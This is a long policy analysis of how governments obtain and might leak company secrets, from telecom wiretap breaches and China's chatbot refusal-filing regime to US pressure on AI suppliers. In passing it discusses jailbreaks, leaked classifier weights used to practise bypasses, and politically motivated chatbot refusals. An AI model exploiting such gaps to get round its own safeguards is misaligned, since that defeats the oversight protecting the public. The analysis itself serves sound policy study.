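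Two break-ins show what can go wrong with a permanent connection. In Greece, someone listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network, including those of the prime minister and several senior ministers, from August 2004 until March 2005. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The network's Ericsson switches came with software for lawful wiretaps. The intruders planted code that turned this software on directly and copied calls to a set of prepaid phones. Vodafone had no record of the taps because it hadn't bought the separate program that managed and recorded them. Ericsson found the code only after an update by the intruders stopped some text messages from arriving.

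In 2024 American officials discovered that a Chinese state-backed group called Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine US telecoms companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the group had copied some information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign spy service could use such information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching. The group also took call records from other parts of the networks, so removing the wiretap systems wouldn't have kept the group out.

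In both cases the intruders attacked phone companies, so neither is direct evidence of how well a ministry protects a file. The cases are more relevant to systems that give officials access to a running product. OpenAI, for example, let UK AISI switch off individual safeguards during testing. A temporary account for a few testers is a small target, but if a law made every AI company keep such a switch permanently available, anyone who gained control of one could remove that company's safeguards without knowing how they worked.

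### Britain's order to Apple

Early in 2025 Britain's Home Secretary gave Apple a "technical capability notice". According to Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, such a notice makes a company maintain the ability to help when officials arrive with a warrant, which can mean being able to remove encryption, but it doesn't authorise surveillance. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read most of what they store. A court filing indicated that the notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

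The law forbids a company from revealing such a notice without the Home Secretary's permission. But *The Washington Post* reported the notice on 7 February 2025, and *The Times* then wrote that Home Office sources had confirmed it. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that month. Ministers kept refusing to confirm or deny that the notice existed.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears cases about surveillance powers, confirmed that it did. The Home Office had said its leak investigations found no government source, but gave no details of them. The judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the press briefings, according to Stanciuc's *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026). They noted that anyone could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot. Administrative Court Blog's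 *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the Home Secretary also produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's April 2025 disclosures about the case had harmed national security.

Britain seems to have withdrawn the first notice under American pressure and issued another in September 2025, reportedly covering only UK users. Apple challenged the new one in July 2026. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal hasn't yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful and will hear the main case in the first half of 2027. The text of the notice is still secret. New British users still can't turn the setting on, and according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), existing users will eventually have to turn it off, though Apple had set no deadline by late November.

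The public learned that the order existed but not what it said, so nothing that leaked would help a thief. The case supports the civil-liberties objection to private disclosure more than the security one. A government secretly ordered Apple to keep a way round one of its own protections and barred it from telling customers. Apple obeyed the secrecy rule, as far as anyone knows, while officials briefed newspapers. An AI company that received a similar order about its refusals could also be unable to answer what officials were saying about it.

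### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA program for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. According to *The Washington Post*, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group called the Shadow Brokers then obtained the program, and nobody has publicly established how. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published the program in April.

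In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The next month, EternalBlue was also used in NotPetya, an attack that Western governments blamed on Russia's military. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

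This is the worst leak among these cases, and the NSA is presumably better at guarding secrets than most agencies that would inspect AI companies. The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the process is biased.

The AI equivalent would be a government tester who finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret. CAISI and UK AISI instead reported what they found to Anthropic. A company that agrees to inspection could reasonably ask for a written commitment to report findings, since an agency that wants to get past the safeguards of a rival or its own supplier has a motive to withhold them.

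Slow patching also added to the damage from WannaCry. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many computers still lacked it, and some ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported. AI companies can update classifiers on their own servers without this delay, but they can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so leaked details of such a model's safeguards could stay useful to attackers indefinitely.

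### China's 48-hour rule

The NSA mostly found software flaws itself or bought them, but since September 2021 China has required companies to report them. A firm that sells network products in China must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in them within 48 hours of learning of it, often before it has a fix. The rules also restrict publishing details of a flaw before a patch is ready and sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

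The ministry showed early on that it expected to hear about flaws first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool, and told the volunteers who maintain the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the government too.

Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American research group. They found that an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, was among the bodies with access. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained some of the rise in Chinese hackers' use of flaws that nobody had patched.

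The evidence that reports reach the intelligence service is fairly strong, because it comes largely from Chinese organisations' own documents, but there is weaker evidence that spies then use the reports. Hackers might exploit more new flaws because they have become better at finding them, and an outsider usually can't tell whether an attacker read a report or found the flaw independently.

The government designed this system to let an intelligence service read the reports, so better protection against leaks wouldn't help. A company that had to report its classifier's known weaknesses under a rule like this would in effect be telling the state's hackers how to evade the classifier. China's filing system for chatbots already collects companies' refusal tests, although those mainly concern what a chatbot may say.

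### What Microsoft stopped sending

Microsoft runs a programme that tells selected security firms about flaws before it publishes a patch, so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025 hackers that Microsoft linked to China began to exploit flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, around the time it released the first patches. They broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US nuclear-weapons agency that later helped Anthropic check its classifier. Microsoft investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the information but never publicly confirmed a leak. In 2012 it had expelled a Chinese firm from the programme for leaking.

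In August 2025 Microsoft said that firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive code showing how to exploit a flaw. They would instead get a written description at the same time as the patch.

AI companies could copy this by deciding what to share based on the laws the recipient must obey, not on how trustworthy it seems. A Chinese security firm may be honest and still be legally required to file a report within two days. Microsoft's limits also have a drawback, because firms that get less information, and get it later, can't protect their customers as quickly. Microsoft could make the change only because it chose whom to tell, which a company facing a legal demand can't do.

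### Europe's 24-hour rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital parts, also requires manufacturers to report early when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

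In October 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, more than 50 security experts wrote an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that dozens of government bodies would get a live list of unpatched flaws, which could be stolen or used for spying. They also thought researchers would be less willing to report flaws to manufacturers if the reports went straight to governments. The experts wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and wanted companies to report flaws only after they had a fix.

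The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but limited the reports in several ways:

- The first warning needn't explain how the flaw works, and the 72-hour notice asks only for the general nature of the flaw and the attack.
- The manufacturer can mark how sensitive the information is. The national team can then delay passing it to other countries if it has good security grounds.
- In exceptional cases ENISA itself initially gets only an outline.
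- The duty applies only where there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so it doesn't cover flaws that honest researchers have reported privately.

These changes are sensible. Under the last one, companies only have to report flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so a leak would do less additional harm. But the changes mostly limit how much a report contains and how widely it is shared, and do less to control what the first recipient does with it. The duty is less than three months old, so there is little record of how it works in practice.

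The Act provides a reasonable model for reports on AI safeguards. A company could tell a regulator within a day that attackers were getting past its biology classifier, without including a prompt that works. The regulator would know about the problem, but anyone who stole the report would still have to find the jailbreak.

### The labs and the NSA in 2026

The closest current parallel also involves AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about new findings that affect some of the encryption now in use. In a joint statement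 on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat and that they had restricted access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods.

The announcements named no algorithms, but outsiders soon proposed theories. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which methods the NSA's guidance singled out. Valsorda inferred that the labs may have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. These curves help secure much of the web. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of them, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are not yet practical.

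Neither report has official confirmation. If they are right, anyone who read the government's advice closely could guess part of the secret, and someone with inside knowledge passed on more. Knowing which curve to attack could save a foreign laboratory some time. The method, which matters much more, hasn't become public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which investors sold cryptocurrencies and even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, so secrecy also did harm.

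The government also used what it had learned to try to influence the companies' research. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report, all three companies have paused the work, though VandeHei says it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA is considering requiring security clearances and the right to see any findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency may also want to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The agency has legitimate reasons to be careful, since intelligence officials fear, among other things, that China could steal the work. But it both protects American systems and breaks foreign ones, so seeing the findings first would tell it about weaknesses it might prefer nobody fixed. Soghoian points out that only people with access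 to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses.

The companies disclosed voluntarily to some of the same officials who test their safeguards, and details of the method seem to have stayed secret so far. Repairing the encryption will take much longer than repairing a classifier would. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing the affected encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will need more time.

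### Inspection without a known leak

Some governments have inspected companies' secrets for years without a known leak. Microsoft has let governments examine the source code of Windows and other products since 2003, and more than 40 countries and international organisations have joined the programme. Officials can read the code at secure centres in places such as Brussels, Singapore and Beijing, but can't take a copy away.

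Windows code has leaked, but no one has shown that it came from these centres. When parts of Windows 2000 and Windows NT appeared online in 2004, Microsoft said the leak had nothing to do with its government programme, and outsiders traced the files to a commercial partner. The origin of the Windows XP code that appeared in 2020 is unknown, and the person who posted it claimed that hackers had been sharing it for years.

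People who are allowed to read code can learn from it even if they can't copy it. China's participant was an evaluation centre that researchers have since identified as part of the Ministry of State Security. Its staff could have noticed a flaw in Windows, remembered it and passed it on without breaking into anything. There is no public proof that they did, but Microsoft would have had trouble detecting it.

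Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, went further. From 2010, staff with high-level British security clearances examined Huawei's equipment in Banbury. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw their work. No theft of Huawei's code from the centre has been publicly reported.

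The centre was also useful because its board publicly reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering without describing the flaws in enough detail to help an attacker. The board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. Inspectors long struggled to confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. Ristea and Mavroudis found a similar problem with AI models, whose public names don't reliably identify one fixed system.

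Huawei had to learn about the flaws to fix them. Since 2021, a Chinese rule may have required it to report them to Beijing within 48 hours, so even a well-run British centre can't ensure that its findings stay secret once Huawei has them. Likewise, the secrecy of an AI safeguard depends both on who can inspect it and on who can demand information from the company.

### Why there is no leak rate

Counting these cases would reveal very little about how often governments lose secrets, because nobody knows how many they have kept. WannaCry shut hospital departments and made headlines around the world, but an agency that has kept a file secret for 20 years has no reason to announce it, and often can't.

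Some leaks also stay hidden for years, so a count of public leaks can miss them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA-linked tools in 2016, at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools during an American attack rather than stealing them from the NSA.

Ten years without a known leak at an inspection centre wouldn't show that sharing with it was worthwhile. Suppose a centre has a 7% chance of a leak each year and would notice any that happened. It would still go ten years without one about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). But its chance of a leak over three years would be about 20%, which is above the 17% limit in the example of the safeguard with 100 flaws. If the centre notices only some leaks, a clean record is even weaker evidence.

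The cases are more useful for comparing ways of handling secrets. A thief who steals a working attack tool from an agency can use it at once, whereas officials who read code in a supervised room can leak little beyond what they remember. Sharing information with an intelligence service creates a risk even if no outsider ever breaks in.

### How a leaked key differs from a leaked classifier

How bad a leak is depends on what leaked and whether the owner can replace it.

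| What leaks | What a thief can do | What replacing it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Escrowed encryption keys | Read recorded messages as well as new ones | Protects new messages only |
| A working software exploit | Break into every unpatched machine | Stops new break-ins wherever people install the patch |
| Classifier weights | Practise jailbreaks in private | Makes some of that practice useless |
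| Test questions | See what the company checks | Restores most of the test's value |
| Users' flagged conversations | Read them and identify people | Nothing for the people exposed |

A company can retrain a classifier, as Anthropic did within weeks of the bypass of Fable 5. It could also replace classifiers on a schedule, so that a copy stolen from a government would lose value even if nobody noticed the theft. But a new classifier trained on similar examples will probably miss some of the same attacks, and retraining can't take back an answer an attacker has already obtained. A password-stealing program obtained this way may be of little use after a few months, but instructions for making a dangerous virus would stay useful for years.

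A leaked escrow key is harder to recover from. A spy service can record encrypted traffic for years without being able to read it, then quickly decrypt all of it once it gets the key. Changing the key promptly protects only what people send afterward.

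## China's filing system for chatbot refusals

Civil-liberties critics of private disclosure argue that officials who can see a company's refusal rules will end up controlling them. China is the fullest test of this claim because companies there give the state much more detail about refusals than California or the EU routinely asks for. Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must file the words it blocks, the questions it refuses and its scores on its own tests. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

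### How a register became a gate

The idea came from much the same worry that supporters of disclosure have elsewhere. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan dates what seems to be the earliest public call for a register of algorithms to 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment that he found through an advertisement on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, argued that without a register neither the public nor regulators could know whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. When the CAC later consulted experts on its rules, one pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

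China's rules on recommendation algorithms created the register in March 2022. They covered services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". A provider had to register within ten working days of starting the service, so the register couldn't stop a launch. The CAC published short summaries and kept the rest private to protect trade secrets. Officials didn't always understand what they received. Sheehan cites a report of a meeting where staff from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had to explain their algorithms in metaphors.

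Rules on AI-generated media extended the register at the end of 2022. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, changed little on paper. They required chatbot companies to assess their own security and register in the same way as companies already covered.

For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process and found two systems running side by side. The original registration was still largely a formality. For chatbots and image generators open to the public, officials had added a separate model filing, in which they tested the system themselves before it could launch. One lawyer said that "[p]ractice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

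### What a company hands over

The procedure has changed often and seems to differ between provinces, but a company with a new public chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It registers its algorithm in the older system.
2. It tests its training data and its model's answers, and writes a self-assessment report. Under the 2024 requirements, senior managers had to sign the report, including the company's legal representative.
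3. It attaches its user agreement and its annotation rules, which tell the people who label training examples what counts as unsafe.
4. It attaches its keyword blocking list and its test questions, including those the model should refuse.
5. It opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC, so that officials, or an agency they hire, can question the model before the public does.
6. If officials don't like the answers, it retrains the model and they test it again, until they are satisfied.

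Officials therefore get the rules, the error rates and the test questions, though apparently not the model's weights. They tell companies much less. The CAC doesn't publish its questions, but Euronews (2024) reports that they cover political topics and President Xi Jinping. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes someone whose company failed on its first attempt and wasn't given a clear reason. Staff asked people at other companies what to do, and the company passed on its second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The whole process took months. A company that has to guess what officials want has good reason to block more than they would have asked for.

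The public learns even less, because the CAC announces which services have completed a filing but not which are stuck or what it told companies to change. Foreign products go through the process too. According to a 9 November headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple Intelligence had completed a filing for tablets and laptops.

### The pass marks

The numbers come from two documents. TC260, a Chinese technical committee on cybersecurity, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in February 2024. The Standardization Administration of China later issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

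| | 2024 document | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 31 | 31 |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Same |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Same, but covering every language and medium the service offers |
| Acceptable answers to those questions | At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 | Same |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500; it must refuse 95% of a sample of 300 | Same |
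| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500; it may refuse 5% of a sample of 300 | Same |
| When to suspend a user | After three banned inputs in a row or five in a day | After a number the company chooses and announces |

The pass marks have hardly changed, but their legal status is slightly weaker. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% requirement in its main text and moves most of the other figures to an appendix marked "for reference". Bit Wise writes in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that a standard of this type is only a recommendation, though it may become binding in practice.

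Officials often seem to want more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, says provincial regulators often demand higher scores, and it recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and showing a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it has a reason to make the process sound hard. But Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* relates a *Wall Street Journal* report with even larger numbers. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism.

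High scores on these tests prove less than they appear to. If a company's bank of 500 must-refuse questions includes only the minimum of 20 on some risk, its chatbot could answer all 20 and still pass by refusing the other 480, or 96% of the bank. Companies write the questions and usually run the tests themselves, and the question tests don't require them to try jailbreaking the model. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese* describes a "cottage industry" of agencies that coach chatbots for the exam. Officials can, however, use the test accounts to check the scores themselves.

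### Politics and ordinary safety on one list

The 31 risks fall into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
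| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance |

Most of this would look familiar to a European regulator. The standard also requires companies to get consent before training on personal information and to let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. But the first group includes both terrorism and harm to the national image, so even an official interested only in terrorism would receive a company's rules on political speech in the same filing.

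Political content also gets the closest attention. The keyword list and the must-refuse questions need to cover only the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. Bit Wise calls political censorship "the bottom line". The 2024 document included a request for companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons, but it gave no details. The draft national standard omitted that passage, and the final version's list of 31 risks doesn't include malware or biological weapons by name. These are the world's most detailed rules on what chatbots must refuse, but they contain very little about the dangers that most concern British and American testers.

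The questions a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as ordinary subjects such as health and work. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot decline every question about China. At least 90% of the model's answers in the general test must also be free of all 31 risks, including harm to the national image. Users may not notice when an answer leaves something out, whereas they can see a refusal.

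The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), describes the purpose of filing in much broader terms than censorship, saying it promotes innovation and the orderly use of generative AI. The national standard's introduction says the technology has brought convenience but also many new risks, so it is "urgently necessary to establish safety baselines". In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filings and cut companies' costs. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business are among the organisations that drafted the standard.

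This justification is reasonable for much of the list. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is harmful in any country, and China has sometimes acted early on such problems. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions that treat emotional dependence as a risk in itself, as a blog at the University of Cologne explains. One AI companion service was among the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October. The justification is much weaker for political content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the standard uses it for protecting both patients and the state. To anyone who doesn't think criticism of the government endangers the public, the list combines consumer protection with censorship.

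### Registration or licensing

Researchers disagree about how much power the filing gives officials. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, who reports that lawyers have observed many AI firms are now "merely required to register" their assessments with local offices and don't need a licence. Sheehan thinks regulators made registration work like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

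Whether officials can hold back a launch matters a great deal for the civil-liberties objection. Officials with that power can bargain over every answer, whereas mere registration lets them see the rules but leaves companies in control of them.

Sheehan's account fits public chatbots better. Officials test these before launch, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described rounds of retraining. One said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Zhang's description now better fits simpler products. An application that uses someone else's filed model through an API only has to register with a local office of the CAC, and 955 had done so by the end of October 2026.

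Companies had completed 190 filings by August 2024. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* puts the total at 611 in November 2025, and it reached 1,245 less than a year later. The CAC is evidently not using the process to keep the market small. But the growth doesn't show that the process is lenient, because the total includes companies that retrained their models until officials were satisfied. Nobody outside the government knows how many companies gave up, or what the others changed.

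### What Chinese models refuse

The best measurements come from Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations. They chose subjects the Chinese government was likely to censor: events that censors had removed from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The results therefore don't show how often the models refuse ordinary questions.

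BaiChuan refused 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely wrong answers, at about 22%, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

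Pan and Xu checked several explanations other than deliberate restriction. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should also do badly on milder questions, but on 30 less sensitive topics the difference between the two groups mostly disappeared. This is good evidence that somebody made the Chinese models avoid particular subjects, though Pan and Xu say it doesn't prove regulation was the cause.

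Several things could explain why Pan and Xu found refusal rates below the 95% that models are supposed to reach on forbidden questions. Their questions weren't the ones in the companies' filings, and a model can give a bland or misleading answer instead of refusing. They also tested most models through an API, which misses some of the filters in the consumer versions. On Ernie Bot's own site, asking certain questions erased the whole conversation.

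The restrictions also reach people outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a small test in which three Chinese chatbots followed Beijing's official line when the accounts were set to New York and the language to Chinese.

### Refusals without a filing

The Oversight Board found in a July 2026 study that American models also avoid criticising some governments. China's filing rules can't explain their refusals to criticise the king of Thailand. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a protest flyer about him and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

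The Oversight Board also asked the models for opinions. The models refused these requests about equally often for permissive and restrictive governments, but the opinions they gave differed. They were more likely to advise against protesting when the government restricts speech, and they often cited the danger to protesters. That could be ordinary caution, since protesting is riskier in Riyadh than in London. The study also used only seven questions, so its results are a rough guide.

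Training data is another possible cause. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate *Nature* study of how state-influenced text affects American models. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China isn't generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the chatbots. A state that controls what people publish can therefore affect a model's answers without seeing the company's rules or contacting the company.

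### Whether the filing or the law does the work

Censorship in China is much older than the register. Internet companies had long monitored and deleted users' posts under threat of fines or closure, and the 2023 Measures extended this arrangement to chatbots. They ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, and make companies responsible for keeping it out. A company that had never filed a keyword list would still have strong reasons to stop its chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square protests.

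The only comparison over time involves ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models and was based on a version released before the Measures took effect. Pan and Xu warn that its academic origins may explain why it refused less. Even if the Measures explain the difference, they introduced the content rules for chatbots and the duty to file at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

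The history of the register supports the objection more strongly. In less than two years, officials turned a system for informing regulators into a way to hold back products, while the written duty to register hardly changed. Sheehan calls it a "flexible, multipurpose tool of AI governance". People who set up a disclosure system for one purpose can't count on their successors to keep to it. But the CAC also had a 2018 procedure that allowed security assessments of new technologies, and the April 2023 draft of the chatbot rules referred to it. Officials would probably have screened chatbots even without the register.

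Filing seems to make control more exact. Officials receive scores from every company, so they can see that most reach 95% and raise their expectation to 97%. They can check a company's list for a newly banned phrase instead of guessing which prompts would reveal that it is missing. They also keep asking for changes after launch. During a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that companies including 360 and DeepInsight had improved their systems to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately.

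The filing system would be much less effective if companies could ignore the officials. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market and punish its maker under laws that already ban the content. With those powers, it could enforce a good deal of censorship by testing chatbots through an ordinary user account, even if companies kept their keyword lists secret. A regulator that had the lists but neither power could object to them, but would need some other way to make companies comply.

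The clearest evidence would come from comparing the versions of a single chatbot that a company submitted during its filing. The law would be the same for each version, so a rise in political refusals after officials tested the chatbot would show fairly directly what their involvement added to the law's effect. Only the companies and the CAC are likely to have those versions.

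## United States pressure on AI safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials see a chatbot's refusal rules and can also keep it off the market, so it is hard to tell which power gives them control. American officials have mostly had only one of these powers at a time. A December 2025 purchasing memo lets agencies ask suppliers about their system prompts and filters. In the two biggest confrontations of 2026, the government put heavy pressure on a company without first asking for its classifiers. The American cases are therefore better for studying what disclosure adds, although officials have kept some of the evidence secret.

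### What agencies may ask a supplier

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required the language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply these requirements in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the memo there too.

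Agencies must ask every supplier for four things: its acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the two principles. Big AI companies already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for:

- system prompts, particularly on how the model should respond when information is incomplete or open to interpretation;
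- the types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict;
- the methods and results of the company's tests for bias, such as paired prompts on political topics;
- any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules;
- any training or development that took place outside the United States.

In his memo, Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making suppliers disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights", which is sensible for security. But system prompts, filtered topics and political test results are much more useful to an official who wants to change what a model says than to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. The memo therefore creates a fairly small security risk and a larger risk to speech.

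### How neutrality could become pressure

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. The memo offers no test for telling an ideological judgment from an accurate statement that one party dislikes, so the agency has to decide.

Suppose a benefits agency buying a chatbot asks which outputs its filters restrict, and learns that the chatbot won't call a past election stolen but will explain what the courts found. An official who considers this biased can ask the supplier to change it, even if a colleague considers it accurate. Vought told agencies to make the neutrality terms "material" to payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. For many suppliers, changing the rule would be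 cheaper than losing the contract. If the supplier uses the same filters for all its users, the change would also affect the public, though the supplier could limit it to the agency's system prompt.

The administration says it wants reliable answers "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and it has a reasonable case. A government has to choose its software by some criteria, and people who use a government chatbot have good reason to want it neutral. The memo doesn't apply to agencies when they regulate other people's use of AI. The question about foreign rules could also reveal that a supplier had adjusted its model to satisfy Chinese censors. Companies may keep judgments that users can readily see, which gives them a reason to publish their system prompts.

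The effect of the neutrality principle depends largely on who applies it. Andrew Bailey, the Missouri attorney general who threatened to investigate OpenAI over ChatGPT's ranking of Trump, could easily have described his complaint as one about neutrality. The memo sets out what officials may request but contains no evidence of how they have used the answers. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

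### The Pentagon and two contract terms

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned two limits on how the military could use Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Rita Lin, a federal district judge in northern California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude couldn't yet carry out reliably.

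On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus treating the company as both dangerous and essential. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

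Officials could do this without discovering any hidden safeguard, because the two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The military's version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also tested each new model before the military used it. Anthropic could hardly have avoided pressure by keeping the rules secret, since a customer has to know the terms of a contract to follow them.

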